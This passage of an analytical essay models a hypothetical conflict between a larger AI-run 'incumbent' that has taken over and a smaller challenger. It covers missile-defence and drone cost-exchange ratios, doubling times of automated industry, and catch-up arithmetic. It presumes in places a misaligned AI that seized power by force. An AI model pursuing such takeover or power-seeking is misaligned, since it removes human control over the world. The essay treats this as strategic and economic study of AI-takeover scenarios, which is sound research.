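Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would fall far short of even this rule. Its most expensive part would be satellites that hit missiles while their engines still burn. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that fits the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of this would buy and run 7,800 satellites at about $22 million each. Together, the satellites could engage ten missiles at once.

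Satellites carrying interceptors move constantly over the Earth, so most are out of range when a missile launches. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a defender needs. If a missile burns for 100 seconds and the defender takes 30 seconds to react, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second has 70 seconds to reach it. It can travel 280 kilometres in that time, so it covers a disc of about 250,000 square kilometres. Satellites defending against launches from North Korea must circle a band of the Earth of about 350 million square kilometres. Only about one in 1,400 is therefore in range at any moment, and stopping four missiles launched together takes about 5,600 satellites, with no spare interceptors for misses. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year.

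If the interceptor and reaction time stay the same, an opponent that cuts its missiles' burn time from 190 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of satellites needed by about five. The opponent can also attack the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from an American weapons laboratory that put the cost advantage of small ground-launched weapons over undefended interceptor satellites at about 40:1.

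On the CBO's figures, the defender pays about $74 billion over twenty years for each missile it can stop. If a missile costs $100 million, that is 740 times as much, and even an incumbent with 100 times the challenger's output couldn't keep up. Stein and colleagues' lowest price for an interceptor, $1.3 million, which they think unlikely, would reduce the ratio to about 70 before launch costs. An incumbent with 100 times the challenger's output could afford that, but one with 10 times the output couldn't. These figures come from today's contractors. An automated industry might build satellites far more cheaply, but would presumably build missiles more cheaply too.

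Official and outside estimates of Golden Dome's cost remain far apart. General Michael Guetlein, who heads the programme, says it will stay within $185 billion. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he complains that outsiders take the cost of an old system and multiply it. He has conceded that interceptors in space may cost too much to build, according to Defense One (2026). *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that his office first briefed the CBO five days before a Senate hearing in late September. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, priced six designs. The cheapest, at $252 billion, largely fails to address long-range missiles, according to War on the Rocks. An expansive version would cost $3.6 trillion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026).

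Interceptors on the ground or on ships don't have the satellites' problem. The American SM-3 Block IIA, which can hit missiles in space, will cost just under $30 million in 2027. Two of them would cost less than a $100 million missile, which would satisfy Nitze's rule. If the missile released nine convincing decoys, the defender would need twenty interceptors, two for each object, at nearly $600 million, and only a richer side could keep paying that.

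### Drones and interceptors

Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, many of them decoys. Most estimates put the standard attack drone, a copy of Iran's Shahed, at $20,000 to $50,000. The PAC-3 MSE missile, which the American Patriot system fires at ballistic missiles, costs about $4 million. If a defender fires one at a $35,000 drone, the attacker has spent less than 1% as much as the defender, a cost-exchange ratio below 0.01. Lockheed Martin made 620 of the missiles in 2025, or one for every eighty drones Russia launched.

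Ukraine therefore relies mostly on guns, jamming and cheaper missiles, and it increasingly uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. By the start of 2026 it was making roughly a thousand of these drones a day. If three interceptors at $2,500 each destroy a $35,000 drone, the attacker spends almost five times as much as the defender, so the defence easily meets Nitze's rule.

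Damage from the drones that get through can reverse the defender's cost advantage. Suppose Russia sends 100 drones for $3.5 million, Ukraine stops 82 of them with $615,000 worth of interceptors, and the other 18 do $200,000 of damage each. Ukraine loses about $4.2 million, so the ratio of Russia's spending to Ukraine's losses is about 0.8. A few more hits on a power station would matter more than any saving on interceptors.

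Interception rates vary with the weapon. On 7 September 2025 Russia launched 810 drones and 13 missiles, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 747 drones (92 percent) but only four missiles. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine's success rate against ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, after Russia apparently changed how its missiles manoeuvre in their last seconds of flight. Production also favours the attacker. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in mid-2025 that Russia was making 70 to 85 ballistic missiles a month. Defenders usually fire two interceptors at each missile, so stopping a year's output would take about three times as many PAC-3s as Lockheed made in a year.

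Israel and its allies did much better in June 2025, when Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones over twelve days. Israel reported stopping 86 percent of the missiles and over 99 percent of the drones. But the United States fired perhaps 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of its stock, at around $13 million each, and it was ordering only about a dozen a year. The defence held because the war was short. In January 2026 Lockheed agreed to raise output of another interceptor, the PAC-3, to 2,000 a year, but the increase is planned to take seven years.

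Cheap drones are even more effective against valuable targets in the open. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at their airfields. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and American officials thought about ten were destroyed. Even by the lower figure, the drones themselves cost well under a hundredth as much as the aircraft they destroyed, though the operation took eighteen months to prepare. A challenger could use the same method on an incumbent's parked aircraft, transformers or chip plants.

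### What can't move or hide

An aircraft factory is much easier to split up than a chemical works. From May 1944 the Allies bombed the plants that made Germany's fuel from coal, and their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The largest, at Leuna, took 22 raids, more than 6,500 bomber flights and 18,000 tons of bombs. Workers kept repairing it, but it averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. So the new fighters built in the forests often had no fuel.

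Russia has hit similar targets in Ukraine. Between March and May 2024 it knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace.

Chip plants are even harder to protect, because an advanced one costs $20 billion or more and needs clean air, steady power and freedom from vibration. Suppose ten hits from $2 million missiles would ruin a $20 billion plant. To make the attacker spend ten times the plant's cost, the defences could let through no more than one missile in ten thousand. A challenger might do better to stockpile chips, which are small and last for years, and accept that it may lose the plant.

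Electricity may be the easiest of these to spread out. If solar panels cost $500,000 a hectare and a $35,000 drone destroys a tenth of a hectare, the attacker spends $0.70 for each dollar of damage, many times more than it would against a large power station. The substations that collect the power would still be attractive targets.

Better sensing makes hidden targets easier to destroy. The area a moving target could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so an attacker who looks ten times as often needs only a hundredth as many warheads. In June 2025 Israel kept drones and aircraft over western Iran almost continuously, and claimed to have destroyed more than half of Iran's missile launchers in twelve days. Such claims can be wrong, as pilots' claims were in the 1991 Gulf War, but Iran's salvos did shrink within days. An incumbent with ten or a hundred times the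 challenger's output could also build many more surveillance satellites and drones.

Submarines may stay hidden longest. The Office of Technology Assessment examined every known way of detecting them and judged that each either couldn't search enough ocean or could be fooled cheaply. That judgement is 45 years old and assumed that a human navy would be doing the searching. A challenger might not learn that its submarines could be found until they were attacked.

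## How fast could an automated industrial base double?

An industrial base that can't hide its factories can still survive if it builds new ones faster than the enemy destroys them. Its building speed depends on its *doubling time*, the time it takes to produce a second base of its own size. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a four-part series, calculates how long an economy without human workers would take.

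### Counting what each industry needs

Binder starts from the 2017 American input-output tables for 398 industries and from figures on how fast each industry's equipment and buildings wear out. He then replaces the workers with robots and computers and puts all output back into production. The fastest growth such an economy can sustain is its *maximum self-reproduction rate*, also called the Von Neumann growth rate after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

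A toy economy with two sectors, factories and power stations, shows how the calculation works. Identical machines do all the work in both. A machine in a factory builds two new machines a year, each new machine takes 10 megawatt-hours of electricity to build, and a machine in a power station generates 20 megawatt-hours a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 50 machines in each sector, the factories build 100 machines a year, which takes 1,000 megawatt-hours, exactly what the power stations generate. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones and 90 add to the stock, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, or about nine months. No other split can sustain this growth, because one sector would be partly idle.

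With 398 industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation. Let x list every industry's output. Per dollar of output, the matrix A holds the inputs an industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must own. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, output has to cover three needs:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Only one solution gives every industry a positive output, and it determines the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, machinery would rise from 1 percent of American output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to almost 20 percent. Robot factories and data centres together would make up only about 2 percent.

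The equation contains only ratios, so it gives a base with a hundredth of the incumbent's industry the same maximum growth rate as the incumbent, which is generous to a small challenger. Binder repeated a simpler version of the calculation for 18 rich countries and, after setting aside two with unreliable data, found rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. New Zealand's rate was 0.64, well above Germany's, but New Zealand imports much of its machinery, and the calculation treats those imports as products of its own industries.

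### With today's methods

The rate depends heavily on how many hours a week the machines run. With free labour and today's shifts, it is 0.61 a year in the American data. It rises to 0.85 if every plant runs day and night as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, and to 1.38 if the machines never stop. Binder expects a robot economy's rate to fall between the last two. The table adds one cost at a time to each of these rates.

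| Costs included | Emergency running | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 a year (10 months) | 1.38 a year (6 months) |
| + robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| + costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| + goods for people to consume | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

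Replacing the workers costs little in Binder's estimate, which assumes $30,000 robot bodies and computers that can each replace over a hundred people. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls to 0.46, and the industrial base still doubles in a year and a half.

Delays slow growth more. If a base could otherwise double in ten months, materials tied up in a building site for two years miss more than one doubling. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

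The base would grow much more slowly if it had to stop burning oil and gas. Binder estimates that the remaining oil could support building roughly one more capital stock like today's. Coal would last much longer. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, would lower the emergency rate before delays from 0.79 to 0.45. Nuclear power would lower it to 0.50.

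A misaligned incumbent might grow faster than an aligned challenger because it could burn coal without regard for the climate and would have no people to feed. Based on the last line of the table, a challenger protecting a human population could have its growth nearly halved by its people's consumption alone.

### With better methods

Firms designed the production methods of 2017 around expensive workers and cheap loans. In the third part of the series, Binder lets the methods change but allows no new inventions. An economy without people can do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. It should also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in the thirty years a long-lived machine lasts.

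An automated industrial base could also return to older methods that use less machinery. Since 1947, American industry has saved labour by using more machinery per tonne of output, and the maximum self-reproduction rate has more than halved as a result. Binder had a computer choose the best available method for each of 97 comparable products from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combining all these changes gives a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder is most confident about removing offices and similar overheads, and much less confident about how far engineers could lighten each kind of machine.

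At these speeds, construction time becomes the main obstacle. Suppose a base could add r times its own size each year if new factories opened instantly, but each factory opens after a delay L. Its growth rate g then satisfies

g = r e^(−gL)

With r = 2 and a delay of six months, the base grows at 1.13 a year instead of 2. Doubling r to 4 raises the rate only to 1.70. Some delay is unavoidable because even a very capable builder has to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

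### With advanced solar power

The last part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy to set an upper limit on how much new technology could speed up growth. A power system's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into building it. If this time is T, the industrial base cannot grow faster than 1/T, even if no other input is scarce.

Today's solar power has an energy payback time of 1.6 years on this accounting, which includes the energy use of the whole supply chain. Even without the overheads for human workers, an economy running on it would grow at only 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 on today's mix of fuels. Making energy free in the fossil-fuel economy would raise its growth rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

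To find the limit on doubling speed, Binder designed a solar system that could be copied quickly but would not last long. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It has two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystal that works in films half a micrometre thick. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and every part lasts about a year. The film would be easy to shred, but replacing it would take few resources, so an attacker might use more resources than the attack destroyed.

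With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days, which would allow it to double in a week. Counting the energy needed to build the smelters and other plants that make it raises the doubling time to 13 days, and the time it takes to open those plants raises it to 16. Across four designs, with up to twelve days of transport and waiting at each link in the supply chain, the limit on doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

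This figure is a limit for energy alone. Binder notes that robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains, which could slow growth more and are harder to analyse from basic physics. The design also depends on perovskite panels that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

The table shows what each estimate would mean if both sides grew equally fast. A 10:1 resource ratio is a lead of 3.3 doublings, and a 100:1 ratio is a lead of 6.6.

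| Methods | Doubling time | Main limits | Incumbent's lead at 10:1 | Incumbent's lead at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 9 to 14 months | Machinery, construction, energy | 2.4 to 3.9 years | 5 to 8 years |
| Best existing or past methods | 4 to 8 months | Construction time | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Advanced solar, energy only | 10 days to a month | Energy, factories, transport | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 7 months |

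The faster industry can grow, the less time it takes to build a given advantage. A side that doubles faster than its rival can close even a 100:1 gap if it survives long enough.

### The start-up delay

All these rates assume that the base already has the best mix of industries, which today's economy doesn't. If the toy economy starts with 10 machines in factories and 90 in power stations, the factories build only 20 machines a year at first, so the best plan is to put every new machine into factories. After thirteen months, some power stations have worn out and each sector has about 81 machines. Electricity output starts to grow only then. It takes two years from the start to double, then another nine months to double again.

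The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times for the American economy, divided into 71 sectors, while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. With plants running day and night, their output takes 2.4 years to double if new factories open at once, and about four years with realistic delays. If half of output goes into investment and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

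Binder found that tearing down houses, shops and offices for their materials would speed this up by a few months at most. Investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Starting with a small investment also delays growth surprisingly little. In a simpler model, an economy that puts 13 percent of its output into robot-run industry doubles in about five years, and one that puts in 0.1 percent doubles in about twelve.

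An incumbent that has run the world for several years has probably already been through this delay. A challenger that seized an ordinary industrial region would still face it, unless it captured factories the incumbent had already converted.

### Two other estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives a similar figure for robot factories and describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the system can copy itself about once a year with present technology. In the third, molecular-scale machines do the building, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks.

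The second stage is consistent with Binder's estimate, but the first is hard to reconcile with his start-up delay. In his model, electricity output takes almost five years to grow eightfold even if new plants open instantly, so a tenfold rise in industrial output within a few years would require factories to use much less power for each product. For the third stage, Binder calculates that tiny machines would still take weeks to double if they had to store power overnight and send it long distances. He can't rule out several days if they did all their work where they collected the sunlight. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or move energy across a continent.

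In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) worked from the bottom up, counting factories and parts. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because buyers mostly wanted the robots for research and marketing. The two counts of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 imply that growth has continued at about that pace or faster. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, takes eight years to double.

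Production has grown faster when demand suddenly jumped. American fighter aircraft output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2, which would cut the doubling time for arms and drones to between 10 and 16 months.

The first delay is building factories, which takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a robot's joints. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They think more than 15 million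 would take unusual luck.

Their estimate covers only the start-up period, because they assume that humans run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Binder's model, which includes them, reaches a total of 20 million robots after about four years, and he considers the two paths broadly comparable. Drone production could expand sooner because it doesn't need specialised factories. Denain and Rivière think it could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030, up from 16 million in 2025. A side could therefore multiply its weapons well before it could multiply the robots that run its mines and power stations.

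### Reasons to expect slower growth

Most economists expect much slower growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent, because many tasks are hard for machines to learn. Binder objects that such estimates assume AI will stay about as capable as it was in 2023.

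Growth may also be limited by *weak links*, essential tasks that machines can't yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that automation has mainly helped by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster. As machines take over more tasks, the remaining human ones limit output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their projection that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but its own forecast is at least 30 percent. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years.

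Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the tasks that machines can't. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This argument holds for an economy with many willing workers, but an AI that had seized power by force might not have them.

He also points out that a forecast of slow growth is in effect a forecast that full automation won't happen. The war considered here can't begin until AI can run an industrial base, so the economists' case bears mainly on whether and when such a war could happen, not on how fast the two sides would grow once it did. But Binder's calculation can't settle whether or when it could happen. The person who posted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on a forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows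 very little about how likely it is.

Robots are the most likely bottleneck. Moravec's paradox is that walking and grasping are harder for machines than calculating. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model and concludes that people keep working even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. But the paper assumes physical bottlenecks exist and doesn't show that any task is that costly. Human bodies do all these tasks on modest amounts of energy, so an infinite cost seems unlikely, though a cost high enough to delay automation for decades is more plausible.

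Scarce materials would slow the average base very little. Copper is the biggest concern among the common metals. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would dig ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent today, and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much equipment, Binder's emergency rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

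That average assumes the base can reach the deposits. Most of the world's dysprosium, which strong magnets need to work at high temperatures, comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Nearly all platinum-group metals come from three deposits, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Binder's solar design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present power use, though seawater could supply more iodine. An incumbent that controls most of the world's land would hold most of these deposits, so a challenger would have to stockpile materials, find substitutes or settle for worse machines.

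Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links make an economy more vulnerable, because damage to one of them can do great harm. His example is hackers attacking the financial system, but the same is true of bombing chip plants. An attacker could halve a base's growth without destroying half of the base if it found and destroyed the only plant making the base's reducers. A small challenger is more likely than its rival to have only one such plant.

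## Can a smaller industrial base catch up before it is destroyed?

A challenger that starts far behind needs time to draw level, and the incumbent can spend that time attacking it. Leaving the attacks aside for now, the time needed depends only on R and the two doubling times. In t years the challenger doubles t/Tc times and the incumbent t/Ti times, where Tc and Ti are their doubling times in years. The challenger draws level once it has doubled log2(R) more times than the incumbent, which takes

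t = log2(R) / (1/Tc − 1/Ti)

The table assumes that the incumbent doubles once a year.

| Challenger's doubling time | Years to close 10:1 | Years to close 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 9 months | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 years | 30 | 60 |

A slight edge in growth barely helps a challenger. The challenger in the last row needs thirty years to catch up from 10:1, and in that time the incumbent would double thirty times and grow a billionfold. But the sunlight reaching the Earth carries only about ten thousand times as much power as the world uses today, so an incumbent that started at today's world power use would reach that limit after about thirteen doublings.

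### Where a faster doubling time could come from

The challenger might catch up by reinvesting more of its output than the incumbent does. According to Binder, an automated economy doubles about once a year if it reinvests everything and every 20 months if it reinvests half. At those rates, a challenger that reinvested everything would close a 10:1 gap in 8 years and a 100:1 gap in 17 if the incumbent reinvested half. Binder expects the owners of automated industry to reinvest most of their output because they have rivals. An incumbent that thought it had none would feel less pressure to do so, but it could reinvest more as soon as it noticed the challenger.

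Britain is a rare case of a small economy outgrowing a much larger world. Its share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, which moved it from close to the 100:1 case to close to the 10:1 case. That took four centuries, and the rest of the world was trading with Britain rather than trying to destroy its industry.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, also works through a much faster case. A company with a monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and everybody else owns $400 trillion. If the company's stock doubled every month for nine months while the others' stayed constant, it would reach $512 trillion and pass them. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AIs match human workers.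 He later decided that the relevant moment comes after AI software has improved much further, which makes monthly doubling more plausible. But the example assumes that the company's competitors don't grow, and an AI-run incumbent would.

### What a head start is worth

An industrial base that starts growing h years before an otherwise identical rival and doubles every T years is 2^(h/T) times as large. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production when industry doubles yearly. The same head start gives a ratio of 16:1 if industry doubles every six months, and about 17 million to one if it doubles every month.

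The challenger arrives some years after the incumbent has taken over, and the incumbent's growth in the meantime raises R. If the challenger starts two years late with a hundredth of what the incumbent began with, it faces 400:1 if the incumbent's industry doubles every year and 1,600:1 if it doubles every six months. The running cases of 10:1 and 100:1 may therefore understate the incumbent's advantage. They are most realistic if the incumbent's growth has already slowed, or if the challenger begins by seizing part of the incumbent's industry. A copy that broke away with a tenth of the machines would start at 9:1 regardless of when it did so.

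### When the larger side also grows faster

The formula for catch-up time assumes that each side's doubling time stays fixed. Davidson argues that it would shrink as an economy grew, because once AI can do all the work, more output buys more labour, which produces still more output and better technology. He illustrates this with a growth rate proportional to size, which gives

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

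where Y0 is an economy's starting size and k is the same for everyone. In this model, when an incumbent that started at 10:1 has grown tenfold, the challenger has grown by only 10 percent, and the ratio is 91:1. From a start of 100:1, the challenger grows by less than 1 percent in the time the incumbent takes to grow tenfold, and the ratio reaches 991:1.

The same thing can happen even if the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one after a fixed delay. In Davidson's example, a country 50 percent larger than its rival is 14 years ahead when both grow 3 percent a year. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the ratio of their outputs becomes 128:1.

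How far this applies to two automated industrial bases depends on whether the larger one would invent faster. Binder's calculation leaves out invention, but a base ten times as large can run ten times as many experiments and learn from building ten times as many machines, so it would probably invent at least somewhat faster.

Davidson considers four objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, and most of them do little for a challenger:

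- **Trade.** Countries that trade with one another grow as one bloc, so a leader with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the other three quarters. An incumbent at 10:1 already has 91 percent, and the challenger has nobody else to trade with.
- **Self-sufficiency.** Countries depend on one another's goods, so a leader that stopped trading would hurt itself too. Here the challenger would take the loss alone. If its output fell to a third without the incumbent's supply chains, 10:1 would become 30:1 while it rebuilt them.
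- **Precedent.** If 51 people out of 100 band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so everyone has a reason not to start. Davidson replies that a single government can stop its own parts from splitting off. The objection would apply to an incumbent made up of many AIs with different goals.
- **Copying.** A follower can imitate what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

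Copying depends heavily on commerce. Davidson expects American firms to compete to sell their AI abroad and German factories to build the new machines in Germany. Preventing that would take a huge government effort. An incumbent that runs most of the world as a single actor has no competing firms to restrain. But in war each side can collect the other's wreckage, and Davidson doubts that anyone could keep a rival from obtaining a physical product and taking it apart.

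Even perfect copying would leave most of the gap in place. A challenger that matched the incumbent's methods would have the same doubling time, so the ratio would stay constant unless the challenger invested the output it saved on research in growth. If the incumbent spent a fifth of its output on research and the challenger copied for free, the challenger would need about 21 years to close a 10:1 gap. This estimate uses linear interpolation between Binder's two growth rates.

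The model in RAND's study of economic dominance weighs copying against the forces that widen a lead. Suppose copying closes a gap in technology at a rate a per year, and a gap in the use of AI closes by itself at a rate b. Wider use of AI improves the technology at a rate β, because systems learn from being used, and better technology encourages wider use at a rate ρ. When hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds if

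β × ρ > a × b

If each gap would halve in five years on its own, then a and b are both 0.14, and the lead compounds once β and ρ both exceed 0.14, even if the AI doesn't improve itself. The follower can still affect a lead that arises this way, but mostly can't affect one that comes from self-improving AI. RAND uses a hundredfold income gap to mark severe outcomes in its simulations, so a challenger that starts at 100:1 is already at that threshold.

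### A lead of a few months

Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead, disagrees with Davidson about copying. He says that when people do the copying, they work at human speed, so a country whose AIs invent things a hundred times faster than before would have moved on to newer products before anyone understood its last one. Leaks would also stop, because no human would know the secrets.

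He concludes that a lead of a few months in AI could outweigh a large gap in size. If progress ran a hundred times faster than normal, six months would bring fifty years' worth of advances in military technology, and he thinks even a twenty-year lead has arguably been enough in the past century for a small country to beat a large one. He believes a country as small as Israel could use a six-month lead in AI to outgrow the rest of the world. But he concedes that a rival with more than ten times the computing power would probably catch up quickly.

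Davidson replies that copying would also speed up if the followers had capable AIs, and that gains from software must eventually run out. Followers would then reach equally good AI years before they finished the slower work of building industry. Both sides in this war have capable AIs, which supports Davidson's argument. Kokotajlo also assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the small country while it grows, but an incumbent would do both.

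A gap in size could also produce a gap in technology. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years, which is presumably where the figure comes from. By that rule, a 10:1 advantage in output would mean a lead of a century, and 100:1 a lead of two centuries. But the rule holds only if the larger economy is larger because it has better technology. An incumbent that grew by making more copies of the same machines would not have better designs.

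### Ceilings and space

A leader can't keep growing forever on one planet. Davidson points out that it will eventually reach the limits of technology and stop, and that others will then catch up.

Land could soon limit the incumbent's growth. Solar panels of 20 percent efficiency on a tenth of the world's land would supply roughly thirty times the power the world uses now, and an incumbent starting from today's industry would reach that level in five doublings. The challenger would then gain on it until it ran out of land too, when the ratio of their industries would match the ratio of their territories. If industry doubled yearly, a challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's industry but a tenth of the world's land would narrow the gap from 100:1 to 9:1 about three and a half years after the incumbent stopped growing, while one with a hundredth of the land would gain almost nothing.

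Resources in space could remove the ceiling for whoever reaches them. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that grabbing them could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. Davidson isn't sure that a leader could take a larger share of space than it already has of world output. A leader with 60 percent of world output might get 60 percent of the solar system, which would make the existing ratio permanent.

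*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a weaker power could overtake a stronger one in space. Machines would mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the material and use the power to mine more. The essay estimates that matching a rival's array would take about 80 times the rival's initial investment after four years, and about 150 times after five. It puts the chance that somebody could disguise the project for a while, for example by working on asteroids on the far side of the sun, at 20 percent.

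Suppose a challenger put one year's output into such an array and the incumbent noticed four years later. If the incumbent's industry had doubled every year in the meantime, it could match the array with six months' output at 10:1, or eighteen days' output at 100:1. If its industry had already stopped growing, it would need less than one year's output at 100:1 but eight years' output at 10:1, and by then the array would have grown far too large to match. Going to space early could therefore save a challenger at 10:1 that faced a stagnant incumbent, but in the other cases the challenger would mostly just gain time.

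Commenters on the essay doubt the opportunity would arise. One argues that anyone who could build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that no power with that technology would let a rival start a year ahead. Another thinks a project larger than the Apollo programme couldn't be kept secret.

An incumbent might try to block access to space by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds this unlikely to work, because a rocket spends only minutes among the debris. Stopping ordinary rockets would take around a million tons of fragments of the most damaging size, and stopping shielded ones would take more. Human-made objects in orbit today total nearly 15,000 tons. In a war, though, the incumbent could bomb the launch sites.

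### Factories or weapons

Every machine that makes weapons could have made more machines. Let g be the growth rate of a base that reinvests everything, so that a base of size K produces gK a year. If war will begin at time τ and the base switches entirely from factories to weapons at time s, it will have

g × K × e^(gs) × (τ − s)

weapons when the war starts. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives τ − s = 1/g, which is 1.44 doubling times. With yearly doublings, a side should build only factories until about seventeen months before the war and only weapons after that. If the war is less than seventeen months away, it should build weapons at once.

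For a war five years away, this plan gives the challenger 3.4 times as many weapons as building them from the first day would, and an industrial base twelve times as large. The calculation leaves out wear and the time it takes to convert factories.

The incumbent chooses when to attack. If it attacks in the second year, a challenger that followed the five-year plan has no weapons. Factories that can switch from machine parts to drones within weeks would reduce the risk, but the incumbent might attack with only hours of warning.

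Arming early also slows the challenger's growth, so it falls further behind in industrial capacity. Suppose the challenger spends half its output on weapons, so that it doubles every 20 months, and the incumbent matches it weapon for weapon and reinvests the rest. If the incumbent's base starts 10 times larger, matching takes 5 percent of its output at first and a smaller share each year. After five years, a 10:1 ratio between the two bases has grown to 37:1, and a 100:1 ratio has grown to almost 400:1.

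### Holding the challenger flat

The incumbent doesn't need to conquer the challenger to stop it from catching up. It can destroy new factories as fast as they appear. Let the challenger's base be K and the incumbent's R × K, and let both grow at the rate g if nobody attacks them. The challenger adds gK of new industry a year. If the cost-exchange ratio is c, destroying that much costs the incumbent c × gK. The incumbent's own surplus, the amount by which it could have grown, is g × RK. It can afford the attack if

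c × gK < g × RK, which simplifies to c < R

The growth rate cancels, so faster industry doesn't help either side here as long as both have it. The incumbent uses up a fraction c/R of its surplus and grows with the rest, so the ratio rises and the task gets easier every year. After t years the ratio is

c + (R − c) × e^(gt)

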